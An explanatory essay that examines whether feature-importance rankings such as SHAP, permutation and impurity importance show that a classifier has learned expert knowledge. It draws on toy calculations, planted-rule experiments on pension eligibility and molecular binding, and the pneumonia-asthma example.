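# Do feature-importance rankings show that a classifier has learned expert knowledge?

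## The claim and how importance rankings are computed

A feature-importance ranking lists a machine-learning model's inputs, called features, in order of how much each contributes to the model's predictions. A feature might be a blood value, an interval on a heart trace, or a pixel. Researchers compute these rankings mainly for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as patients with and without diabetes. An accurate classifier may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so researchers use the ranking instead. In medicine and chemistry, they often compare the top-ranked features with what practitioners look at when making the same decision. When the two agree, some conclude that the classifier has learned what the experts know.

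Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, make this argument about a diabetes classifier. Their program combines the outputs of four tree-based models and reached 94.83% accuracy on 2,000 records from a hospital in Frankfurt. They computed SHAP values, a kind of attribution score (a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction). Averaged over patients, the scores ranked glucose first (0.42), body mass index second (0.28) and a measure of family history third (0.19). All three are textbook risk factors. The scores for glucose also stayed near zero below 100 mg/dL and rose steeply between 120 and 140, a range that includes the diagnostic threshold of 126. From this agreement with medical knowledge, they infer that the program "has learned clinically valid representations rather than spurious correlations".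 In the same discussion they also call the agreement "face validity", which is a much weaker claim that the model looks right to people who know the subject.

Four months later, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) handled a similar ranking more carefully in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*. They studied 233 patients who had had weight-loss surgery, 147 of whom were in remission from diabetes. In their best model, a neural network, the features with the largest average SHAP values were the percentage of weight regained, weight before surgery, and body mass index before and after it. Clinicians would expect all of these, but the researchers call such rankings "hypothesis-generating and model-specific, not definitive evidence of a stable biological hierarchy". Their sample was small and came from one hospital. Several features also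 nearly restated the outcome, since current HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is part of the definition of remission. When they removed everything recorded at the same time as the outcome, the model's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) fell from 0.889 to 0.760. They are less cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they describe the SHAP analysis as a "model validation mechanism", arguing that a model consistent with clinical knowledge is more credible.

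The habit is common among people who build models. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers from medicine, finance, retail and other fields. All ten used rankings of averaged attribution scores somewhere in their work, and some used them to check that the top features matched their expectations. In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) would make the check a formal requirement, which a clinical model would fail if its explanations rested mostly on features without a plausible mechanism. They also warn that a feature may have high SHAP values because of confounding (a common cause behind both the feature and the outcome) or an artefact (a regularity created by how people collected or labelled the data).

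Written out, the step from ranking to expert knowledge needs five premises.

1. The scores describe the model. If glucose stands at the top, the classifier's output really does depend heavily on the glucose value.
2. The ranking is stable. Another scoring method, another training run or another equally accurate model would put much the same features on top.
3. The features mean what their names say. The column headed "glucose" carries information about blood sugar and not, for instance, about which clinic ordered the test.
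4. Agreement with experts would be unlikely had the model not learned what they know.
5. Using the right features amounts to having the knowledge.

Conclusion: the model has learned what the experts know.

Papers that draw the conclusion usually defend part of the argument. Syed and colleagues tested stability by recomputing the ranking on five different splits of the data and comparing the order of the top five features by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders. The average τ was 0.92 on the Frankfurt data and 0.88 on a second data set. This supports premise 2, but only for changes in the training data. It doesn't support premise 4, which looks weak here because doctors diagnose diabetes by high blood glucose. A classifier could hardly do well on these data without relying on glucose, whether or not it had learned anything else.

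Whether premise 1 holds depends on how the importance scores are computed. The methods below measure different things, and a toy model illustrates the differences. The model computes a risk score f = 2x₁ + x₂ from two independent, normally distributed features, each standardised to average 0 and variance 1. The true outcome is this score plus random noise. We can see from the formula that x₁ counts twice as much as x₂.

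### Impurity importance

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as whether glucose exceeds a threshold. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. At each node, the algorithm picks the question that makes the two resulting groups purest, meaning closest to containing a single class. A feature's impurity importance is the total gain in purity from the questions about that feature.

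For classification a common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. With G for impurity, the gain from a split at node t is

Δ(t) = G(t) − (share going left) · G(left) − (share going right) · G(right).

The importance of a feature in one tree is the sum of p(t) · Δ(t) over all nodes that split on it, where p(t) is the fraction of all cases that reach node t. Its importance in a forest is the average over the trees. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) gives the same definition, but with entropy or, for numerical outcomes, variance instead of the Gini index.

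In a sample of 100 patients, half of them diabetic, G = 0.5. A split on glucose produces two groups of 50, one with 40 diabetics and one with 10. Each group has G = 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the split adds 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18 to the importance of glucose. The tree then splits the high-glucose group by body mass index into 25 patients who are all diabetic (G = 0) and 25 of whom 15 are diabetic (G = 0.48). Average impurity in that group drops from 0.32 to 0.24. Since only half of the patients reach this node, the split adds half of 0.08, or 0.04, to the importance of body mass index.

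For a long time, nobody knew what quantity this procedure estimates. For numerical outcomes, Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that if the features are independent and uniformly distributed and their effects add up, the importance of each feature tends to the variance of its own contribution. If this also holds for normally distributed features, as Scornet's argument about rescaled features suggests, a forest trained on the toy data gives importances of 2² = 4 for x₁ and 1² = 1 for x₂.

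The trees must stop growing early, because when they are grown until each leaf holds a single case, a feature's importance also includes its fit to noise. Scornet advises against computing the measure from such trees at all. When features interact or depend on each other, the contribution of a single feature also has no unique definition. For a model that multiplies its features, Scornet shows two trees that divide the cases into exactly the same groups but assign different importances. In each tree, the feature used for the second split gets the larger share.

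### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works for any model. One measures the model's error, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases so that each patient receives some other patient's value, and measures the error again without retraining. With L for the loss, y for the true outcome and x^π for the case with feature j shuffled,

importance of j = average of [L(y, f(x^π)) − L(y, f(x))].

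In the toy model with squared loss, replacing x₁ by another patient's value x₁′ shifts the prediction by 2(x₁′ − x₁). The noise in the outcome is unrelated to that shift, so the mean squared error grows by the mean of 4(x₁′ − x₁)². The mean squared difference between two independent draws with variance 1 is 2, so the importance of x₁ is 4 · 2 = 8. The same calculation for x₂ gives 1 · 2 = 2. More generally, Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) proved in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* that when effects add up and f is the true regression function, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution.

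Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. They tested the consequences on simulated data with ten features and known coefficients. When all features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, linear models still ranked the features correctly, but forests and networks ranked those two above three others with the same coefficient of 1, and frequently above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Shuffling correlated features produces combinations that the training data never contained, and forests and networks extrapolate badly to them. Premise 1 therefore holds only in a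 weak sense, because the scores do describe the forest, but largely its behaviour on cases that never occur.

### SHAP values

Both diabetes rankings use SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP adapts a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. It treats a single prediction as the venture and the features as its members.

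Let v(S) be the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. Adding feature i to the set changes the expectation by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). How large the change is depends on what one knew already, so the Shapley value averages over all possibilities:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all d features.

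Two features can be revealed in only two orders. In the toy model, revealing x₁ first moves the expectation from 0 to 2x₁, and revealing it second moves the expectation from x₂ to 2x₁ + x₂. The change is 2x₁ in both orders, so the SHAP value of x₁ is 2x₁. The same calculation gives x₂ a SHAP value of x₂. Lundberg and Lee give the general formula for linear models with independent features, which is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. The SHAP values for one case always add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee also proved that, given v, SHAP values are the only way to split a prediction into a sum that has this property and two others: absent features get nothing, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature counts for more.

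The proof doesn't specify what "knowing only the features in S" means. One can draw the unknown features from the whole dataset, or only from cases that resemble the current one in the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these choices and note that the two versions coincide only when the features are independent. For example, suppose a model computes f = x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Under the first version, x₂ gets a score of zero. Under the second, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. Readers of a bar chart labeled "SHAP" are seldom told which version it uses.

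### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces a complicated model by a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The program describes the case as a set of components, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It switches off random selections of them and records what the classifier outputs for each altered version z. Then it fits a linear model g with a limited number of components, choosing the weights that make

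Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. The factor π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the original case, so that close neighbours dominate the fit. The weights of g are the attribution scores. If switching off a feature of the toy model means setting it to its average of zero, the linear fit is exact and the weights are 2x₁ and x₂, the same as the SHAP values.

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks. The obvious way to score a feature there is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this goes wrong with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the sole reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to start from a neutral reference input, the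 baseline x′ (for images, often a black picture), move in a straight line to the actual input, and collect the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, this gives the correct score of 1 for the function that flattens out. The scores always add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. For the toy model, with the averages as the baseline, the scores are again 2x₁ and x₂.

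The choice of baseline can determine the importance scores. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores 1/2. With (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both results are valid because they measure differences from different starting points, but a ranking built on such scores depends on the baseline chosen.

### From single cases to a ranking

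SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients score one prediction at a time. To get a ranking, software usually takes the absolute value of each score, averages over all cases and sorts the features by the result. For a standard normal variable, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the mean absolute SHAP values in the toy model are about 1.6 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues instead sum the absolute weights over the cases and take the square root.

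| Method, applied to f = 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impurity importance (regression trees that stop early) | 4 | 1 | 4 : 1 |
| Permutation importance, squared loss | 8 | 2 | 4 : 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 : 1 |
| Mean absolute Integrated Gradients, baseline at the averages | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 : 1 |
| LIME, square root of summed weights over 1,000 cases | 40 | 28 | 1.4 : 1 |

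All five methods rank the features in the same order. The gaps between scores mean little across methods, because some grow with the coefficient and others with its square. The gaps are not clinical effect sizes either, but an endocrinologist consulted by Algeffari et al. expected colleagues without data science training to read them that way.

Even in this simple model, averaging hides differences between cases and the direction of each feature's effect. In about 30% of cases, |x₂| exceeds 2|x₁|, so x₂ has the larger SHAP value in magnitude. The model f = −2x₁ + x₂ produces the same ranking and the same importance scores, but if x₁ is glucose, that model treats high blood sugar as protective. No clinician would say it knows anything about diabetes, even though its importance ranking is perfect. This is a problem for premise 5, and one reason Syed and colleagues were right to also plot the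 scores against the glucose values.

Ranking by mean absolute value understates rare features most. Some of the developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed complained that it hides features that matter greatly in the few cases where they occur. Suppose a model adds 10 points to the risk score for a condition that 1% of patients have, and half a point for each unit of a standardised, normally distributed blood value. The blood value ranks higher by mean absolute SHAP value (0.4 to 0.2), but the rare condition ranks higher by permutation importance under squared loss (2.0 to 0.5), even though both measures are calculated exactly for the same model.

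The methods also differ in whether they use the true outcome. Permutation importance compares predictions with outcomes, and impurity importance uses the outcomes of the training cases. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, in the forms given here, use only the model's output. If the outcome were random and unrelated to either feature, both features in f = 2x₁ + x₂ would have a permutation importance of zero, because shuffling a feature cannot make worthless predictions worse. Their SHAP values would still be 2x₁ and x₂. A high SHAP value shows that the model's output depends on a feature, but that feature may carry no information about the outcome by itself. One example is a suppressor, which a model uses to remove noise from another feature.

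### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people, here experts, expect. Ribeiro and colleagues require LIME's explanations to be at least locally faithful, meaning that they must match the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

A ranking can be faithful to the model without seeming plausible to an expert, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose x₁ in the toy model is a code for the hospital that treated the patient and x₂ is the glucose value. A ranking that puts the hospital code first, 1.6 to 0.8, is faithful, but a diabetologist would find it absurd. Now suppose a program ranks the features by how often a diabetes guideline mentions them, without ever running the model. It puts glucose first and the diabetologist approves, but the ranking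 would be the same for any model.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier whose faithful explanations would look implausible. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with explanations from LIME. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations were useful because they showed the classifier relying on a cue that an expert would not use. Sarpong and Commey cite a real example of the opposite, a plausible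 but unfaithful explanation. In experiments on guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting the pixels behind an image classification, the highlighted pictures looked much the same after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers.

Researchers can measure how faithfully an explanation reflects a model when the model is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features mattered to the model. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. Large networks and ensembles are too complex to check this way. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method or side effects of altering the data.

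Researchers use agreement with experts to judge either attribution methods or models. To judge a method, some draw a box around the object in a photograph and measure how much of the attribution falls inside, which assumes that the model relies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may contribute too, and in their own picture of a cabbage butterfly the method also highlighted pixels on the leaf. Syed and colleagues use agreement to judge the model, which assumes that the method correctly identifies what the model uses. A match between a ranking and a textbook cannot support both assumptions at once. For it to count in favour of the diabetes classifier, there must be separate evidence that the SHAP values are faithful to that classifier.

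## What counts as having learned expert knowledge

A doctor who diagnoses diabetes knows that blood glucose matters, and a classifier whose output depends on glucose has that much in common with the doctor. Premise 5 takes this overlap for the whole of the doctor's knowledge. What the doctor knows about glucose falls into at least five grades, and a classifier might have some of them and lack others:

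1. Relevance: glucose is related to diabetes.
2. Direction: high glucose points towards diabetes, not away from it.
3. Thresholds: after a night without food, the line lies at 126 mg/dL.
4. Combination: if the patient has eaten, a single reading counts only from 200, and only together with symptoms such as constant thirst.
5. Reasons: diabetes keeps blood sugar high even without food, but a meal, steroids or a severe infection can also raise it for a while. A doctor who knows this knows when a reading above the line does not mean diabetes.

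An importance ranking is evidence only about relevance, and even then it lists whatever features the model uses, including suppressors. It doesn't show whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the prediction, where any cut-off lies, or whether conditions are combined with "and" or "or". Syed and colleagues plotted their scores against the glucose values, which showed a direction and an approximate threshold, but only for glucose.

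### Direction and thresholds

As the toy model showed, averaging absolute SHAP values hides the direction of an effect, so models with identical bar charts can make very different predictions. For example, with independent, standardised features, x₁ + 0.5x₂ and −x₁ + 0.5x₂ both have bars of about 0.80 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂. If each model flags the patients whose score is above zero, they disagree on about 70% of patients.

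A signed plot would distinguish these models. One such plot, in *Identifying key multi-modal predictors of incipient dementia in Parkinson's disease*, shows each participant as one dot per feature, positioned horizontally by SHAP value and coloured from blue for a low feature value to red for a high one. In a plot like this, the red dots for x₁ would lie on the right for x₁ + 0.5x₂ and on the left for −x₁ + 0.5x₂.

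The sign of a single SHAP value does not reliably show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the model's output. For example, a model might have standardised body temperature, x, as its only feature and output x², because both fever and a dangerously low temperature raise the risk. The average output is 1, so the SHAP value is x² − 1. For a patient at x = −2 it is +3, which a reader could take to mean that a higher temperature would be worse, but warming this patient would lower the output. At x = 1 the SHAP value is zero, although the output is rising with temperature.

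Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. For neural networks and other flexible models, the scores for one case are in general no better than a random guess for predicting whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The proof covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that meets two conditions: the scores add up to the output minus the average output, and if the model is a sum of one effect per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Linear models are an exception. The theorem also applies only to the scores for one case. A dependence plot, which plots the SHAP values of many patients against their feature values, would show the U-shape of x².

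Dependence plots are also useful for finding thresholds. A cut-off that the model uses appears as a jump or a steep stretch of the curve, like the rise between 120 and 140 in the Frankfurt data. *Using Explainable Machine Learning to Improve Intensive Care Unit Alarm Systems* recommends using SHAP values to determine the point from which a feature has a positive or negative impact on the prediction. But the SHAP value changes sign even in a linear model, where risk rises evenly and there is no threshold. The change occurs at the feature's average in the data, so the same model would give a glucose "threshold" of 130 in a diabetes clinic where the average is 130, and 95 among healthy volunteers whose average is 95.

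### How features combine

Two models can also give every feature the same importance but combine the features differently. Suppose one computes 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ and the other x₁ · x₂. In the product model, knowing x₁ alone leaves the expected output at zero, while learning x₁ after x₂ moves it from zero to x₁x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of x₁x₂/2. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.32 for both features in both models. A signed plot can hint at the difference, because high values of x₁ have both positive and negative SHAP values in the product model.

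Interaction scores distinguish a model that adds two features from one that multiplies them. *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS*, a research plan for predicting repeat strokes, defines the interaction of two features as the difference between the SHAP value of one when the other is present and when it is absent. This is zero for the sum x₁ + x₂, but for the product x₁x₂ it is the entire output. The researchers plan to plot these scores for eight features, which makes 28 pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and the effect of a rule that needs three conditions at once is spread over several pairs.

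The easiest way to measure how much a ranking can miss in practice is to use a planted rule, which is a labelling rule that the experimenter chose and therefore knows. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) used one that the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented in 1993. Under this rule, a pensioner gets a benefit for visiting a husband or wife in hospital if six conditions hold. One sets the minimum age at 60 for women and 65 for men. Another requires the pensioner to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. The other four concern marriage, savings, past contributions and presence in the country. The data had 12 relevant features and 52 columns of noise.

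Researchers who tested a neural network on eligibility decisions concluded that it is "possible to know what is important without knowing why". The network, trained on 50,000 cases, classified 99.8% of new cases correctly. Its SHAP values were low for the noise and high for every relevant feature except gender, where a low value was right because gender matters only for applicants between 60 and 65. By the usual standard, the network had learned the eligibility rule. But on applicants who met every condition except possibly the one about age and gender, it got 60.2% right, while answering "not eligible" every time would have scored 57.5%. On a similar test for distance and type of patient, it got 64.4% right, against 50% for random guessing, although SHAP had ranked both features high.

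The training data made this possible. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that ineligible applicants in Bench-Capon's original data failed about four conditions on average. A program that checked only four of the six conditions could therefore classify 98.95% of applicants correctly. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, it scored 98.5% and 97.2% on the two special tests.

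SHAP did expose another failure in this experiment. A network trained on only 2,400 cases of the original kind reached 99.0% accuracy, but gender and type of patient were missing from its top 20 features, and distance scored no higher than noise. So a ranking that lacks features the rule needs can be good evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, but even a complete ranking doesn't show how the model combines those features.

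Some researchers extract rules from neural networks instead of ranking features. A rule states how features combine, so it can be checked against the correct combination. *LogicXGNN* (2025) tests rule extraction on artificial graphs, made of nodes and links, that may contain a house, a wheel or a grid. The planted rule requires any two of the three shapes. If the shapes are equally common, a ranking would place them level whether the rule required at least one, any two or all three. *LogicXGNN* reports recovering the complete rule. However, *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that parts of the rule *LogicXGNN* extracted conflict with the planted one.

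### Planted rules in chemistry

In a harder version of the problem, chemists want to know which fragments of a molecule make it bind to a protein, and a network that predicts binding might show them. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues tested this on real molecules with invented labels in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). They wrote 16 rules for when a molecule "binds", joining up to four of ten common fragments with "and", "or" and "not". One rule required a primary amine (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen atom between two carbons) and a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons).

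They also designed their data to rule out the shortcut that the pensioner data had allowed. For each rule, they collected 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent fragments. The rule about amine, ether and phenyl has eight such combinations, so its 9,600 molecules included 3,600 that lacked exactly one of the three fragments. They trained two kinds of graph network, which represent a molecule as atoms and the connections between them, and held back about a tenth of the molecules for testing. The graph convolution network's AUC on these test molecules was at least 0.99 for all 16 rules.

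To check whether the networks had learned the rules, the researchers scored every atom with Integrated Gradients and computed a second figure, the attribution AUC. It works as follows for a single molecule:

1. Label each atom 1 if it belongs to a fragment that the rule requires, and 0 otherwise.
2. Compare every atom labelled 1 with every atom labelled 0. The attribution AUC is the share of pairs in which the atom labelled 1 has the higher score, with ties counting half.
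3. For fragments that must be absent, reverse the signs of all scores first, because these atoms should count against binding. If the rule has both kinds of fragment, average the two results.
4. If the rule contains "or", or if a fragment occurs several times, try each admissible labelling and keep the best result.

Suppose the two atoms in a required fragment score 0.5 and 0.1, and the molecule's other three atoms score 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. There are six ways to pair a fragment atom with one of the others, and the fragment atom scores higher in every pair except 0.1 and 0.3. The attribution AUC for this molecule is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The final attribution AUC is the average over the test molecules. The model AUC compares whole molecules instead of atoms.

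| Planted rule (results of McCloskey and colleagues) | Model AUC, graph convolution | Attribution AUC, graph convolution | Attribution AUC, message-passing network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
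| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

For rules about a single fragment, the attributions fell almost entirely on the correct atoms. For longer rules they often fell on other atoms, although the networks' predictions were nearly as good. Either the networks had not learned these rules, or they had and Integrated Gradients gave the wrong attributions. To find out which, the researchers edited molecules. One molecule satisfied the rule requiring an amine, an ether and a phenyl, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. Several ring atoms outside these fragments had high attribution scores. The researchers altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still had all three fragments, but its predicted probability of binding fell to 0.20. For the rule in the last row of the table, changing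 one double bond that isn't part of the rule cut the probability from 0.97 to 0.018.

They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC. The networks had picked up other structures that happened to accompany the required fragments in the database. Balancing the fragments against each other had not removed these correlations, and the test molecules shared them, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem. It counts in favour of the attributions that they did reveal it and also pointed to the atoms worth changing.

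The researchers could compute an attribution AUC only because they had written the rule. For real proteins, where the rule is unknown, they suggest guessing one, relabeling the real molecules by it, training a network on the new labels and checking whether the attributions recover the guessed rule. They tried this for the protein ADRB2 with a rule that required a benzene ring, a two-carbon chain and a charged amine. The model AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance, because the network relied mainly on the amine. It still gave a probability of 0.995 to an edited molecule that broke the rule. If a network can't learn from these molecules a rule that fits them perfectly, a network trained on the real binding data probably hasn't learned the real mechanism either.

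Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, found the same gap in simpler models. They described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries for small substructures, and trained logistic regressions, random forests and naive Bayes classifiers on rules that each required three fragments. Many models had very high AUCs but poor attributions, and the researchers traced the errors to the data. Under a rule that required benzene, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, benzene wasn't among the 20 features most correlated with binding, presumably because so many non-binding molecules also contained it. Models therefore gave it little weight. Adding non-binding molecules that had two of the three fragments reduced this kind of error. The opposite error, credit for fragments outside the rule, came mostly from correlations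 across the whole database, where ethers tend to occur with benzene and alkynes. This error persisted after the researchers added the extra molecules.

Attributions from models trained on real binding data can agree well with experts when the negative examples are molecules confirmed not to bind. Poelking, Chessari and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful machine learning models and machine-learned pharmacophores from fragment screening campaigns*, used X-ray screens of more than 50 proteins, which had recorded both the small molecules that bound and those that did not. Before any model existed, human experts had marked the atoms they thought responsible for binding. The correlation between their marks and the attributions ranged from 0.58 to 0.95. Replacing the confirmed non-binders with untested molecules made the task easier. The AUCs rose to almost 1, but the attributions became more diffuse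 and explained binding less well.

However, a model could agree with experts about which atoms matter without learning the whole rule for binding. The binding site with the correlation of 0.95 had an AUC of only 0.77, while another had an AUC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.74. According to the researchers, some sites bind molecules through a simple feature, such as an acid group, which model and expert both find easily. Many molecules with an acid group still fail to bind, for instance because they don't fit into the site, and the model can't distinguish these from the molecules that do bind.

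### Recent planted-rule studies

The 2018 networks were small by current standards, but later work has kept the method and made the question more precise. In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) labelled 50,000 real molecules by seven structural rules and treated the atoms named in a rule as the correct explanation. This assumes that the networks have learned the rules. That is plausible for the simplest rules, such as "contains boron", because three of the four networks they trained scored above 99% on weighted F1, an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The best network scored 93% for "contains a ring of more than six atoms", but fewer than 6% of the molecules have such a ring, so a program that always answered "no" would score about 92%. An attribution method that failed to highlight the large rings might therefore be describing that network correctly.

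Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed the assumption by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand, so that the rule each one follows is certain. Each network detects one fragment, and none made a mistake on millions of real molecules, so any error in the attributions must come from the attribution method. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two popular methods designed for graph networks, mostly did no better than chance. Integrated Gradients did best. With one of the two output stages tested, it ranked the atoms perfectly for most of the networks, but for one fragment it made errors on about 15% of molecules. In another network, it gave a carbon atom outside the fragment a higher score than some atoms inside it, although that carbon had no effect on the output.

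They also built two versions of one network that give identical predictions on real molecules. Integrated Gradients picks out the fragment cleanly in one version but spreads credit to neighbouring atoms in the other, which performs some redundant computations. A low attribution AUC is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network follows the wrong rule. The case against the 2018 networks still stands because the edits changed their predictions, and that result doesn't depend on the attribution scores being correct. The hand-built networks have an unusual design, so it is unknown how often attributions go wrong this way in trained networks.

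Benchmarks for attribution methods do not yet fully account for either finding. *NICE* (2026) still evaluates explanations on "fluoride and carbonyl" and "unbranched alkane and carbonyl", and treats the planted fragments as the right answer. Both rules were among the 16 that McCloskey and colleagues planted, and their networks had attribution AUCs between 0.61 and 0.83 on them. If a new network relies on similar accompanying structures, the benchmark will penalize a method that faithfully shows them and reward one that gives a plausible answer by highlighting the fragments a chemist expects.

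### Why a rule holds: pneumonia and asthma

In these experiments somebody wrote the rule, so a departure from it is an error by definition. A model trained on hospital records can be right about the data in every respect and still lack what a doctor knows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

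Another program in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. The treatment linked asthma to survival but was not among the features. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, because doctors there treated asthmatics the same way.

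The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could see the negative coefficient for asthma and change it.

An importance ranking would not have revealed the problem. A lung specialist expects asthma to matter in pneumonia, so a ranking with asthma near the top would have looked like medical knowledge. A signed plot would have revealed it, because the direction of the effect contradicts what doctors believe, but explaining that direction still required knowing how the hospitals treated asthmatics.

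Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and included ten pairwise interactions. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, and a doctor can read every part of it. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was low below 30 and raised from 50 to 200. This fits the medical view that values above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the people who recorded them had apparently entered every normal value as zero. The heart rate curve was flat across this gap, which could be mistaken for knowledge of the normal range.

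The asthma effect appeared again, but this time the researchers could delete it or redraw it with the opposite sign. Whether they should depends on what the model is for. The abstract of a later talk on this work, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual treatment can leave it in, but a doctor deciding whom to send home can't, because sending asthmatics home would end the treatment that kept their risk low.

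The readable model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed to remove or edit both effects if further investigation confirmed this suspicion.

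## Important to the model and informative about the outcome

The pneumonia models used asthma because it helped predict who would survive in the hospital records. But a model can also depend heavily on a feature that has no relation to the outcome, or ignore one that every specialist considers informative because another feature supplies the same information. Experts rank risk factors by how much each one reveals about the disease, whereas attribution methods rank features by how much each one changes the model's output or its error. The two rankings can differ even when the experts and the model are both right.

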